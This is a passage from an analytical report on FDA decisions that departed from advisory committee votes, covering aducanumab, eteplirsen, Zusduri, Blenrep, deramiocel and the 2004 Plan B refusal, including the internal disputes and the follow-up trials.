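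HHS OIG found from the file that the agency's reviewers never agreed. The statisticians opposed approval, while the lead clinical reviewer and the clinical pharmacologists thought EMERGE and the supporting evidence justified traditional approval. Dunn and more senior officials chose accelerated approval, a compromise that hardly anyone had argued for when the panel met.

### The FDA's reasons and the critics' answer

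On the day of the approval, Dunn sent a memo to the panel's chair, the neurologist Nathan Fountain. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) explained that the panel's doubts about the conflicting trials had led the agency to consider accelerated approval again. Dunn wrote that the FDA had discussed that route earlier in the drug's development, but not directly at the panel meeting, which had focused on clinical benefit. According to Dunn, the agency had now found substantial evidence that aducanumab reduces plaque and concluded that the reduction was reasonably likely to predict benefit. Dunn also cited the "tremendous unmet medical need" of patients.

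The claim that plaque removal predicts benefit rested partly on EMERGE, where people who lost more plaque tended to do better. It also rested on similar drugs that seemed to fit the same pattern, in particular lecanemab, which Biogen was developing with the Japanese company Eisai, and Eli Lilly's donanemab. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who led the FDA's drug center, and her colleagues denied that accelerated approval was a fallback after a bad vote. In *Aduhelm's 'Complex' Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval*, the trade publication Pink Sheet quoted the FDA side as saying that the route "fit like a glove".

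Lon Schneider, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Southern California, told Alzforum that the decision was "face-saving" by officials who had championed the drug too openly to back down. He may be right, but the scientific objections matter more because they would hold even if everyone at the FDA had acted in good faith.

The main objection to the approval concerns the ENGAGE trial. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) notes that aducanumab cleared plaque in both trials, in amounts that rose with dose and time. Patients in ENGAGE did not benefit, however. The conflict between the trials therefore cast doubt on plaque clearance as a surrogate for clinical benefit, as well as on the drug, and the FDA could not resolve that doubt by changing the standard of approval.

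The correlation in EMERGE between plaque loss and slower decline was also weaker evidence than it appeared. Biogen randomized who received the drug, but not how much plaque each person lost. Those who lost the most may have differed in other ways, such as by tolerating more infusions, and so might have declined more slowly anyway. The statistical reviewer found no compelling link between plaque and benefit, and argued that trials designed to measure decline should be judged on decline.

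The data for the other drugs were early. Lecanemab's mid-stage trial had missed its main clinical goal. Donanemab's had met its goal, but it was small, and Lilly announced the result only in January 2021.

### Whether this was an override

The approval of aducanumab was probably not an override in the strict sense, because the FDA decided a different question from the ones the panel had answered. The panel voted that the trials did not prove a clinical benefit, and the FDA did not grant the traditional approval that would have required such proof. The panel had leaned toward the agency's view that the drug reduced plaque, with five members voting yes and none voting no, but it had not voted on whether reducing plaque would benefit patients.

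Yet doctors could now prescribe a drug that ten of the panel's eleven experts thought had not been shown to work. An agency that can look for a new question after losing a vote never has to override its panel, and agreement rates may not reflect the disagreement at all.

An agency can have good reasons to change the legal route to approval in the middle of a review. New data may arrive, or the panel's criticism may show that the original route was wrong. The fair test is whether the new question avoids the objection behind the panel's vote. If a panel had rejected a drug only because its trial was too short to show longer survival, the agency could meet that objection by approving the drug on a well-established surrogate, with a survival trial to follow. The panel's objection to aducanumab was that two identical trials disagreed, and that objection applied almost as strongly to the surrogate.

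The FDA could have remedied this by asking the panel about accelerated approval. It was among the options at the agency's first formal meeting with Biogen about the stopped trials, 17 months before the panel met. Officials could have put it to a vote as a fifth question in November 2020, or reconvened the panel in the spring of 2021, when they had donanemab's results to show. The FDA's target date for a decision was June 7, which left little time after April, but it had already extended that date once.

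Members might well have voted no, and the FDA could lawfully have approved the drug anyway. But officials would first have had to defend the surrogate in public to people who knew about ENGAGE. Dunn's memo came too late to prompt that discussion. The FDA's Cavazzoni did not consider such switches the norm, but told Pink Sheet that "there will continue to be situations such as that one".

### What followed

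Three members of the panel resigned within days. In his resignation letter, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history."

The label was also disputed. The FDA approved the drug for "the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", although the trials had included only people at an early stage. The American Academy of Neurology had warned against a broad approval before the panel met. The House committees found that the FDA itself had suggested broad wording to Biogen in 2020. Some Biogen staff feared that the company would lose credibility, but an internal document recorded "NO plan to push back". The agency reasoned that the antibody would bind amyloid at any stage, and that patients who got worse on treatment should not fall outside the approved group. In July 2021, a month after the approval, the FDA narrowed the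 label at Biogen's request, recommending that treatment start only in early disease.

Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and forecast peak annual revenue of up to $18 billion. But the Cleveland Clinic and the Mount Sinai health system refused to administer it, the Department of Veterans Affairs left it off its drug list, and several insurers would not pay for it. Biogen halved the price. In April 2022 Medicare, which insures most Americans old enough to have Alzheimer's disease, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Europe's regulator had meanwhile recommended rejecting the drug, as Pink Sheet noted alongside *Aducanumab Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility*. Biogen withdrew its European application while the recommendation was being re-examined.

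These hospitals and insurers had no formal role in deciding whether aducanumab could be sold, but their refusal to use it or pay for it had much of the effect that the panel's advice would have had if the FDA had followed it. When a regulator overrides its panel to approve an expensive drug, it meets this kind of resistance because others have to pay for the drug. This second check is missing when a product is cheap or its harms fall on bystanders.

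The House committees published their findings in December 2022 and recommended that the FDA keep proper records of its dealings with companies and set rules for joint briefing papers. Biogen responded that it stood by "the integrity of the actions we have taken", according to *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* in Becker's Hospital Review. That month, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also made it easier to withdraw drugs that fail and created a council within the FDA to oversee accelerated approval.

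To check whether aducanumab was typical, the inspector general's office (HHS OIG) then examined 24 drugs with accelerated approval, 10 that interviewees had flagged as worrying and 14 chosen at random. It found similar problems in only two others, so the case was an outlier and accelerated approval looks sounder than the scandal suggested. HHS OIG asked the FDA to define when the new council must advise on an application. The FDA declined, and HHS OIG closed that recommendation as unimplemented on May 18, 2026. It closed a second recommendation, on keeping records of meetings, as implemented.

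None of these changes requires the FDA to return to an outside panel when it changes the basis for an approval, and the council consists of FDA officials. Many advisers would accept an explanation instead. *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2024 survey of more than 400 committee members, 94 percent of whom wanted the agency to develop a process for explaining decisions that go against a committee.

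Biogen gave up on aducanumab in early 2024, citing financial reasons. Gutis (2020) reports in an updated version of *Aducanumab Setback?* that the company would take no new patients, end trials in May, and stop supplying the drug to existing patients after November. The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish its confirmatory trial, but the company shut the trial down with about 1,000 patients enrolled, according to a Pink Sheet notice that accompanied *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate* (2022). Whether aducanumab slows Alzheimer's disease is therefore still unknown and will probably remain so.

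### Do later amyloid drugs bear the decision out?

The FDA's defenders have a serious argument, because the agency expected in 2021 that clearing amyloid would slow the disease, and two later drugs that clear amyloid do slow it. In lecanemab's main trial, which had 1,795 participants and finished in 2022, people on the drug worsened over 18 months by 0.45 points (27 percent) less than those on placebo, on the same scale as in EMERGE (p < 0.001). Donanemab's trial, with about 1,700 participants, found a difference of 0.7 points, or 29 percent. In June 2023 a panel voted 6 to 0 that lecanemab's trial had confirmed a clinical benefit, and a year later another voted 11 to 0 that donanemab was effective. The FDA granted both drugs traditional approval. Pink Sheet's *Relitigating Aduhelm* quoted Cavazzoni's claim that the work on aducanumab had "led to a leap in our understanding of amyloid".

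These results are evidence against the view, held by some in 2021, that amyloid was a dead end. They also make it more likely that aducanumab worked, since the 0.39-point effect in EMERGE is close to lecanemab's 0.45. The FDA's judgment about amyloid in general has held up better than that of its harshest critics.

But this defence is weaker evidence for plaque as a surrogate than it seems. Roche's antibody gantenerumab also lowered amyloid, and in November 2022 it failed to slow decline in two large trials. Defenders answer that it removed less plaque than Roche had expected, and that a drug must clear most of the plaque quickly. If so, showing that a drug reduces plaque is not enough, and someone must work out how much reduction predicts how much benefit. Even after lecanemab succeeded, the FDA did not rush to declare amyloid a validated surrogate and preferred to judge each case separately,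 as Pink Sheet reported in connection with *As Aducanumab's US FDA Review Progressed, Support Grew For Accelerated Approval*.

The later panel votes don't contradict the 2020 vote either. Those panels judged measured effects on patients in trials that had run to completion, with no identical trial that had failed. The 2020 panel had asked for that kind of evidence. When companies produced it, advisers voted yes unanimously, so it is hard to argue that the 2020 panel was simply hostile to amyloid drugs.

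Accelerated approval trades certainty for speed, which is worthwhile only if patients get the drug sooner. Aducanumab brought in $3 million in 2021, enough to treat about 54 people for a year at the original list price. Lecanemab's trial was already running when the FDA approved aducanumab, and would have finished at the same time without that approval. Medicare agreed to pay for lecanemab more widely in July 2023, after the FDA granted it traditional approval based on that trial.

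## Eteplirsen, Blenrep and Zusduri: other drugs approved after a negative vote

The FDA approved aducanumab without asking its advisory committee the deciding question, which was whether a surrogate endpoint justified accelerated approval. It had asked the same committee that question about eteplirsen in April 2016. The committee voted narrowly against accelerated approval, and the FDA's own reviewers agreed. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, overruled them all, and the FDA approved eteplirsen that September.

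Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Patients make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They grow weaker through childhood and adolescence and usually die of heart or respiratory failure before they are 40. The drug causes muscle cells to skip part of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can make a shortened form of the protein. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, have a similar short form. Eteplirsen suits about 13 percent of patients with Duchenne. When the FDA was reviewing it in 2016, the agency had not approved any treatment for the disease.

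### Twelve boys and a trace of protein

Sarepta's case rested mainly on one trial with 12 boys. Four received a low weekly dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks all 12 took the drug. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo the FDA later published with memos from both sides of the dispute, describes the trial. The drug had no measurable effect on how far the boys could walk in six minutes at 24 or 48 weeks. Treated boys seemed to keep the ability to walk somewhat longer than 13 untreated boys from Italian and Belgian registries, but the two groups declined at the same rate on a broader test of movement.

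That left dystrophin as a surrogate. Researchers had reported in a 2013 paper that the share of muscle fibers containing dystrophin had risen to 23 percent of normal. Sarepta promoted the finding, which gave families great hope. But the FDA found problems with the laboratory work and had three pathologists re-read the stored images without knowing which boy or date each came from. They found an increase only in the low-dose group, and none in the four boys who had switched from placebo.

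Counting fibers also exaggerates the effect, because a fiber with the faintest trace of dystrophin counts the same as a healthy one. A second method, the Western blot, measures how much protein a sample contains. By that measure, the boys' dystrophin averaged 0.93 percent of normal after about three and a half years on the drug. Nobody could tell how much of that came from the drug, since only three boys had usable samples from before treatment. Sarepta added samples from six other patients, and the earlier samples came from a different arm muscle.

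### The votes on April 25, 2016

For accelerated approval, the committee first voted on whether eteplirsen raised dystrophin to a level reasonably likely to predict a benefit. BioWorld (2019) gives the result as 5 to 8, and adds that one member said he had meant to vote yes. The FDA's file counts his corrected vote, which makes it 6 to 7. In the later vote on traditional approval, three members thought the trial gave substantial evidence that the drug worked, seven did not, and three abstained.

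The consumer representative and both patient representatives cast three of the six votes for accelerated approval. The other ten committee members voted 7 to 3 against. Lay members are on the committee to bring a different view of risk, and their votes count equally, but the question was scientific.

Five of the members who voted against accelerated approval said that the studies were not adequate or well controlled. Four were concerned that boys with more dystrophin had not clearly done better. More than 50 people spoke in the public session, including most of the boys in the trial. Families described children who had regained abilities, and one video showed a boy jumping into a minivan seat that he had previously struggled to reach. Formal tests had recorded a decline in every patient in the trial. Even so, two members who voted no said the testimony suggested that the drug worked, and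 that they had voted no because of how the question was worded.

### Woodcock overrules the reviewers

Woodcock told the FDA's internal investigators that she had been leaning toward approval as early as 2014. She and her staff had met patient groups six to twelve times, and she spoke repeatedly at the panel meeting, where she reminded members that wrongly rejecting a drug also harms patients. On May 4, nine days after the vote, she told the review team that she intended to approve eteplirsen, though she had not yet seen their draft reviews.

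The reviewers persuaded Woodcock to wait for better data from a newer study. Its researchers had taken biopsies from the same muscle before treatment and after 48 weeks, and FDA staff watched the laboratory analyze them. On June 3 she wrote to Sarepta that she expected to grant approval within four business days if the results showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin.

The data came on June 27 and were disappointing. Across 12 boys, dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22 to 0.32 percent of the normal amount, depending on how the analysts treated readings too faint to measure. Only one boy had gained more than 1 percent. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the drug, compared the increase to removing 1/32 of an inch of snow from a sidewalk covered in ten inches.

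Both sides now agreed that eteplirsen produced some dystrophin, but they disagreed about whether so little could matter. Woodcock argued that nobody had established a minimum useful amount, and that a boy who walked for six months longer would have gained something important. She cited a study of boys with a mutation that may let them make traces of dystrophin naturally, who kept walking about two years longer than others. She also found that, among the trial's boys who could still walk, those with more dystrophin had declined more slowly.

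Unger replied that experts had put the useful minimum at around 10 percent of normal, and that different laboratories' measurements were too inconsistent to compare at such low levels. He thought an enzyme might work in tiny amounts, but a structural protein was unlikely to. The review team also wanted Sarepta to test much higher doses, because only a very large dose had greatly increased the drug's effect in monkeys.

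Unger had the better argument on the evidence. Woodcock was right that the threshold was unknown, but accelerated approval requires a reason to expect a benefit, and an unknown threshold is not a reason. The boys in her strongest example had so little dystrophin that Western blots on four such patients detected none, so the link between dystrophin and their longer walking was conjecture. Her comparison within the trial involved fewer than a dozen boys, and the six-minute walk did not show the same pattern.

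Some of Woodcock's reasons had little to do with the surrogate. She told the investigators that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", and that without approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Funding for research is a real consideration in a rare disease, but Sarepta's need for it was not evidence that eteplirsen worked.

### An appeal that nobody decided on the science

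Unger appealed to the commissioner in July 2016. An internal board led by Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, reviewed the appeal, but its rules limited it to two procedural questions, whether Unger had been able to make his case and whether Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. The board concluded that both had happened and advised against sending the decision back to Woodcock. But it called her early involvement troubling and feared that this had discouraged debate among the staff.

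The board also noted that nobody except Woodcock had formally judged Unger's scientific objections. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or convene a panel of experts to do it. Borio added that she personally thought the data did not support approval, and warned that an ineffective drug might deter companies from developing a better one.

Califf did neither, and on September 16 he deferred to Woodcock's "judgment and authority", according to Lincoln Daily News. He found no sign that patient groups had unduly influenced her. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he wrote that he had no more technical expertise than the officials already involved. That November he said he did not think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions" (BioCentury, *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision*, 2016).

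That rule is sensible because it keeps politicians from picking drugs. But here the career official he deferred to was one of the two parties to the dispute. Two days before the ruling, Unger told him in a note that the approval was "simply a judgment call by Dr. Woodcock", as quoted in BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*.

The approval should count as an override, because the FDA granted the accelerated approval that the panel had voted against. The 48-week data were new and addressed some members' complaint about poor controls. But they made the effect look smaller, and Woodcock had announced her intention to approve the drug before they existed. If the FDA departed from the panel because of new evidence, it could have shown the members that evidence and asked them to vote again.

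### What the follow-up trials showed

The FDA required Sarepta to run another trial, with results due in 2021. RAPS reported that it would compare eteplirsen with a placebo, but the one Sarepta set up, MIS51ON, compares much higher doses with the approved dose. The trial began only in 2020, and by late 2025 Sarepta had not reported an outcome. If boys on the high and low doses decline at the same rate, that result won't show whether the drug works equally well at both doses or not at all.

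The newer study, which had supplied the 48-week biopsies, finished but did not settle the matter either. It enrolled 30 untreated boys for comparison, but half left before the end. The researchers also judged the group unsuitable as a control because the boys had different mutations, which make the disease progress differently. They instead compared the treated boys with records of other patients, the kind of comparison that had not convinced the panel.

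The best test of Woodcock's reasoning came from golodirsen and casimersen, two drugs related to eteplirsen. She wrote in her decision memo that a randomized trial of a related compound could show whether dystrophin predicted benefit. Sarepta began that trial, ESSENCE, in 2016 and compared the two drugs with a placebo over 96 weeks. In November 2025, nine years after eteplirsen's approval, the company announced that the treated boys had not climbed stairs significantly faster than those given the placebo. Sarepta blamed disruption from the pandemic and said it would still ask the FDA to convert the two drugs' accelerated approvals to traditional ones. Viltolarsen, a competitor's drug of the same type, had also failed to beat a placebo in 2024.

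These results are evidence against the surrogate the FDA relied on, though they do not prove that eteplirsen is useless, since a small benefit is easy to miss in a disease that progresses unevenly. Califf had written that the flaws in eteplirsen's development "should not be allowed to establish a broad precedent". By early 2021 the FDA had also approved golodirsen, viltolarsen and casimersen because they increased dystrophin, before anyone had shown that such an increase helps. Europe's regulator refused eteplirsen in 2018.

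### Zusduri: a 4 to 5 vote, then approval in three weeks

Zusduri, made by UroGen, treats a kind of bladder cancer that rarely kills but often comes back. Surgeons usually remove the tumors under general anesthesia, and many patients are old and need the operation repeatedly. Zusduri is a gel that sets inside the bladder and slowly releases mitomycin, an established chemotherapy drug.

UroGen gave Zusduri to all of the roughly 240 patients in its main trial. Three months after treatment started, 78 percent had no detectable tumor, and about four in five of those were still clear a year later. In May 2025, the FDA's cancer panel voted 5 to 4 against the drug when asked whether its benefits outweighed its risks for patients whose disease had returned. Members who voted no wanted a randomized trial. These tumors return at very different intervals, so without a control group they couldn't tell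 how much longer the drug had kept patients free of cancer.

The FDA approved Zusduri in June, about three weeks later, for the same group of patients that the panel had considered. It is the clearest override in this section because the approval involved no new trial, narrower use or change of question. But the panel had opposed the drug by only one vote.

The decision to approve Zusduri was easier to defend than the one on eteplirsen. Tumors seldom vanish on their own, so a high rate of complete responses is good evidence that the drug has an effect, even without a control group. The panel was unsure how large that effect is, and how long it lasts, compared with surgery. An official could reasonably accept that uncertainty for a treatment that may spare an elderly patient an operation. But the FDA gave the drug traditional approval, which does not depend on a later trial to confirm the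 benefit, so UroGen has little reason to run the comparison the panel wanted.

### Blenrep: a narrower approval

GSK's Blenrep treats multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, with an antibody joined to a cell-killing drug. The FDA first gave it accelerated approval in 2020, after a panel backed it 12 to 0. In 2022 it failed to beat an existing treatment in its confirmatory trial, and GSK withdrew it from the US market at the FDA's request.

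GSK applied again with two trials of Blenrep combined with other drugs. In the larger one, with 494 patients, Blenrep with bortezomib and dexamethasone controlled the cancer for a median of 36.6 months, against 13.4 months for a standard combination. About nine in ten patients had eye damage, which was often severe but usually improved when they paused treatment. In July 2025 the panel voted 5 to 3 against the bortezomib combination at the proposed dose, and 7 to 1 against another with pomalidomide. Members objected that GSK had not worked out whether a lower dose would control the cancer with less harm to patients' sight.

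In October the FDA approved only the bortezomib combination. GSK had sought approval for patients who had tried at least one earlier treatment, but the FDA limited it to those who had tried at least two. In the trial, such patients went a median of 31.3 months without their cancer progressing, compared with 10.4 months on the standard combination. The label carries a prominent warning about eye damage, and doctors can prescribe the drug only through a program that requires eye examinations.

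The panel had weighed a large benefit against a serious side effect, and the FDA changed the balance by approving the drug for patients with fewer alternatives. That answers part of the objection, but the FDA left the dose as GSK had proposed it, despite the complaint about it. Blenrep is therefore a partial override, since the FDA followed its panel in rejecting the combination with pomalidomide and only partly addressed the objections to the use it approved.

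### Deramiocel: a second Duchenne drug, and a refusal

Ten years after eteplirsen, many families again testified at an FDA panel meeting about a Duchenne treatment. Capricor Therapeutics' deramiocel consists of cells grown from donated hearts. The FDA had rejected it in July 2025 for lack of substantial evidence but agreed in March 2026 to review new data, according to NeurologyLive (2026). Capricor announced that in HOPE-3, the late-stage trial that produced the data, the treatment had slowed the loss of arm function, the main measure, by 54 percent and had also slowed the decline of the heart's pumping ability (BioSpace's *Capricor Heads Back to FDA With Pivotal Results for DMD Cardiomyopathy Therapy*).

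The FDA asked the panel about the therapy's effect on the heart because Capricor had applied for approval to treat the heart disease that Duchenne causes. On July 29, 2026, the panel voted 9 to 3 that there was not substantial evidence of a benefit. *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) reports that FDA scientists had voiced doubts about the data beforehand. The same day as the vote, the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy reminded families in *Thank You for Raising Your Voices During the Deramiocel FDA Advisory Committee* (2026) that the vote was not binding.

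Capricor then dropped its focus on the heart and sought approval to preserve arm function in patients who were already losing it, supported by 24 months of follow-up data. The FDA moved its deadline from August to November to consider the new request (BioPharm International, *FDA Extends Deramiocel PDUFA Date to November 2026*, 2026). If the agency had said yes, it would have approved a drug that its panel had just rejected, but without overriding the panel's vote, much as it had with aducanumab. The new request had a better basis than aducanumab's, however, because arm function was the trial's main measure and mattered directly to patients.

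On November 20 Capricor disclosed that the FDA had rejected its Duchenne cell therapy, and said the rejection cited "clinical deficiencies". In its own statement, the FDA accused the company of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding and changes to the statistical plan after the fact (Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). Capricor disputes the allegation. If it is true, it undermines the arm results as much as the heart results, because how hard a patient tries on a movement test can depend on whether he thinks he is getting the drug, and approving the therapy for a narrower use would not solve that problem.

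| Drug | Panel vote (yes–no) | Main objection | Use approved | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | 6–7 | Poor controls, and no clear link between dystrophin and function | Same as voted on | Yes |
| Zusduri, 2025 | 4–5 | No control group | Same as voted on | Yes |
| Blenrep with bortezomib, 2025 | 3–5 | Eye damage at the proposed dose | Fewer patients, same dose | Partly |
| Blenrep with pomalidomide, 2025 | 1–7 | Eye damage at the proposed dose | None | No |
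| Deramiocel, 2026 | 3–9 | Benefit to the heart not shown | None | No |

### Why some drugs got through

*Disagreements Between FDA and its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC)* (Ayon Verduzco and Yeboah, 2020) reviewed six cases in which the FDA departed from its cancer panel. When the agency was more lenient than the panel, the main influences were precedent and a new mechanism that gave patients another option. When it was stricter, they were trial design, meaningful endpoints and data integrity. Deramiocel fits the second pattern, although in that case the panel also voted no.

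Unmet need explains these decisions less well than officials' statements suggest. Eteplirsen had no approved rival, but patients with recurrent bladder tumors could have surgery, and myeloma patients had many other drugs. The FDA refused deramiocel even though its patients had few options for treating their failing hearts. Need seems to influence how much uncertainty officials will accept once they believe a drug has some effect, which is reasonable.

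The effect of patient advocacy is harder to assess, because it was intense in both Duchenne cases and the outcomes were opposite. Unger received 2,792 emails urging him to approve eteplirsen, and some of the letters to reviewers were abusive, but the pressure did not change his position. It may have affected Woodcock's priorities, but she had long thought her staff too conservative about accelerated approval. The decisive difference in 2016 was that the official with the power to sign favored the drug. Approving a drug for a narrower use, as with Blenrep, is the only feature of these cases that addresses a panel's reasons for voting no.

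### Who enforces the promised trial

An accelerated approval is easier to justify if a later trial can reverse it. This matters more after an override, because outside experts have already doubted the evidence. Unger predicted in 2016 that eteplirsen would stay on the market whatever its follow-up trial showed. He pointed out that the FDA had never succeeded in taking a drug off the market for lack of a confirmed benefit after accelerated approval. In 2011 it had revoked approval for one use of the cancer drug Avastin, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

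The FDA has since forced a drug off the market. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. Its maker resisted, and the FDA did not force it off the market until April 2023. Blenrep's first approval ended much faster, within weeks of the failed trial, because GSK cooperated. GSK also had other trials running and a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, while Sarepta's business depended heavily on its Duchenne drugs.

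The delay with eteplirsen raises a different problem, because the FDA had no failed trial to act on. The agency can withdraw a drug if its maker does not pursue the required study diligently, but it took no such step against Sarepta when the 2021 deadline passed. Parents would have fought to keep the drug, and officials would have had to withdraw it without proof that it didn't work. A 2022 law addresses this by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval, when the agency has the most leverage. If Sarepta had needed to enroll boys in a randomized trial before selling eteplirsen, it would have had a strong reason to hurry. Families would also have had a reason to join, since the trial would have been one of the few ways to get the drug.

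## Plan B, 2004: refusal after a vote in favour

The FDA approved eteplirsen and Zusduri against its panels' advice, but with Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, it refused a change its panels had recommended. In December 2003, two FDA committees meeting jointly voted 23 to 4 in favor of letting people of any age buy the drug without a prescription. The agency refused in May 2004. The FDA eventually approves most products its panels favor, but in this case approval took nine years and two rulings by a federal judge.

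Plan B contains levonorgestrel, a synthetic hormone. Taken after unprotected sex, it can cut the risk of pregnancy by up to 89 percent, mainly by stopping the ovary from releasing an egg. It works best within 24 hours and may fail after 72, so a woman who must first find a doctor may take it too late. Its known side effects, such as nausea, are mild. The drug was controversial because teenagers would use it, and because some people feared it could stop a fertilized egg from implanting in the womb. Researchers have not shown that it does, but they cannot rule it out.

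The FDA approved Plan B as a prescription drug in 1999. The table shows who could buy it without a prescription after each later decision.

| Date | Who decided | Who could buy it without a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | FDA | Nobody |
| August 2006 | FDA | People aged 18 and over |
| March 2009 | Federal judge | People aged 17 and over |
| December 2011 | Health secretary, overruling the FDA | Still 17 and over |
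| April 2013 | FDA | People aged 15 and over, for a newer one-pill version |
| June 2013 | FDA, to satisfy the judge's second order | Anyone, for the one-pill version |

### The votes of December 2003

US law requires a prescription only for drugs that people cannot use safely without medical supervision. Plan B's original maker, Women's Capital Corporation, applied in April 2003 to sell it over the counter to all ages. It submitted a study of whether people understood the label and an "actual use" study of whether they took the pills correctly.

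FDA leaders had tried to influence who would judge this evidence. Judge Edward Korman recounts in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009) that the drug center normally proposes committee members, but this time the commissioner's office sent down its own names. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, testified that several of these people had little experience of clinical trials and were active in the anti-abortion movement. The commissioner's office said it wanted a "balance of opinion". The new members were too few to change the result, unlike the clinic owners on the peptide panel in 2026.

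Besides the main vote, the panel agreed unanimously that Plan B was safe to use without a prescription. It also voted 27 to 1 that the findings of the actual-use study applied to the general population, including adolescents. This last vote makes Plan B a clear override, because the FDA then refused non-prescription sale on the same point.

### Too little data on younger teenagers

Steven Galson, the acting director of the drug center, signed the refusal on May 6, 2004. He wrote that the company had not shown that girls under 16 could use Plan B safely without supervision. Only 29 of the study's 585 participants were aged 14 to 16, and none were younger. In a separate memo he argued that adolescents change so quickly that researchers could not use older girls' behavior to predict that of younger girls. He feared that easy access might lead them to take more sexual risks, such as using condoms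 less.

Some of the FDA's own experts shared this concern. One reviewer who supported approval also thought the sample was too small to assess risky behavior, and the head of the agency's pediatric office agreed that younger adolescents needed separate analysis.

Most of the staff thought the evidence was sufficient. They had found five more studies with over 11,000 participants, more than 1,000 of them 16 or younger. In these studies, easier access to emergency contraception did not increase unprotected sex or sexually transmitted disease. Galson objected that some participants had received more instruction than a shopper would. The staff checked the two largest studies and found that the instruction only summarized the package leaflet. In the company's own study, 82 percent of girls aged 16 or under took the second pill on time, compared with 78 percent of older participants.

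John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, argued that a girl's maturity affects whether she decides to have sex, but not whether she can follow the instructions on the packet afterwards. The FDA had never applied Galson's test to condoms or spermicides, which anyone can buy. The agency had also told the company in 2002 that it could extrapolate data from adults to adolescents.

The staff had the better argument. Galson's worry was a legitimate public health concern, but the available studies contradicted it, and a younger girl who has already had unprotected sex faces a greater danger from pregnancy than from the pills. His objection also did not justify refusing nonprescription sales to adults. In March 2004, the company had offered to keep the prescription requirement for girls under 16. The FDA called that proposal preliminary and incomplete, and did not fully review it.

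### What the Government Accountability Office found

Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to examine the refusal. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) compared the decision with the 67 others the FDA had made since 1994 on switching drugs from prescription to over-the-counter sale. Advisory committees considered 23 of the applications. Plan B's was the only one the FDA refused after a favorable vote.

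GAO identified four unusual features of the decision. The officials who would normally have signed it disagreed with it and did not sign. Senior management was more involved than in other such cases. Galson's reasoning about cognitive development was new, as he acknowledged. Officials gave conflicting accounts of when the agency had made its decision.

The conflict over timing was the most serious, because a decision made before the reviews were finished could not have depended on them. Jenkins and Kweder told GAO they had learned soon after the panel meeting that the answer would be no. The staff finished their reviews in April 2004. Galson said he was "90 percent sure" in January but decided only in the last few weeks. On May 2, four days before he signed the letter, he emailed the pediatric office for help with wording on adolescents' cognitive development.

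The FDA replied that senior officials naturally take part in controversial decisions and discuss possible outcomes before the reviews are complete. That is reasonable, but the FDA's examples of similar involvement were the approvals of thalidomide and mifepristone as prescription drugs, not over-the-counter switches. GAO did not examine the FDA's contacts with other parts of the executive branch, so it could show that the process was irregular but not whether the White House had influenced it.

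### Two more years of delay

In July 2004 Barr Pharmaceuticals, which had bought the rights to Plan B, applied to sell it without a prescription to people aged 16 and over. By January 2005 Galson was satisfied that 17-year-olds could use it safely, and he asked Jenkins to draft an approval for people aged 17 and over. Before Galson could issue it, Lester Crawford, the acting commissioner, took away his authority to decide. Galson knew of no other head of the drug center who had lost that power.

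The review then stopped for seven months. Senators Patty Murray and Hillary Clinton blocked Crawford's confirmation as commissioner until the health secretary promised a decision by September 1, 2005. The Senate confirmed Crawford in July. In late August he postponed the decision again, although he accepted that the data supported sales to people aged 17 and over. He wanted public comment on whether the agency needed a new regulation to let pharmacies sell the same drug with or without a prescription, depending on the buyer's age.

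Susan Wood, who directed the FDA's Office of Women's Health, resigned within days. She wrote to Crawford that his decision "contradicts both the FDA mission and my commitment to women's health". Frank Davidoff, a member of one of the two advisory committees, resigned in October.

The FDA received about 47,000 comments and concluded the following summer that it did not need a regulation after all. It announced on July 31, 2006 that it could approve sales to adults within weeks. The next day the Senate held a confirmation hearing for Crawford's successor, Andrew von Eschenbach, whom the same senators had promised to block. Von Eschenbach set the limit at 18 rather than 17, reasoning that shops already had systems for checking that age.

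The FDA originally refused the drug because there was not enough data on girls under 16. Two years later, it was denying the drug to 17-year-olds, although its own officials thought they could use it safely.

### The court's finding of bad faith

Women's health advocates, individual women, and girls and their parents took the FDA to court over Plan B, but the drug's manufacturers never did. In 2001 a group of 66 organizations filed a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone can make to the FDA, asking for over-the-counter sales at all ages. Annie Tummino and other plaintiffs sued in January 2005, and the FDA denied the petition in June 2006.

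Judges usually defer to an agency on scientific matters, but they can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", including one that officials made because of political pressure that is irrelevant under the statute. No law required the FDA to explain why it had departed from its panel, although one requires this of air quality officials. The plaintiffs had to use the agency's conduct to prove improper motives.

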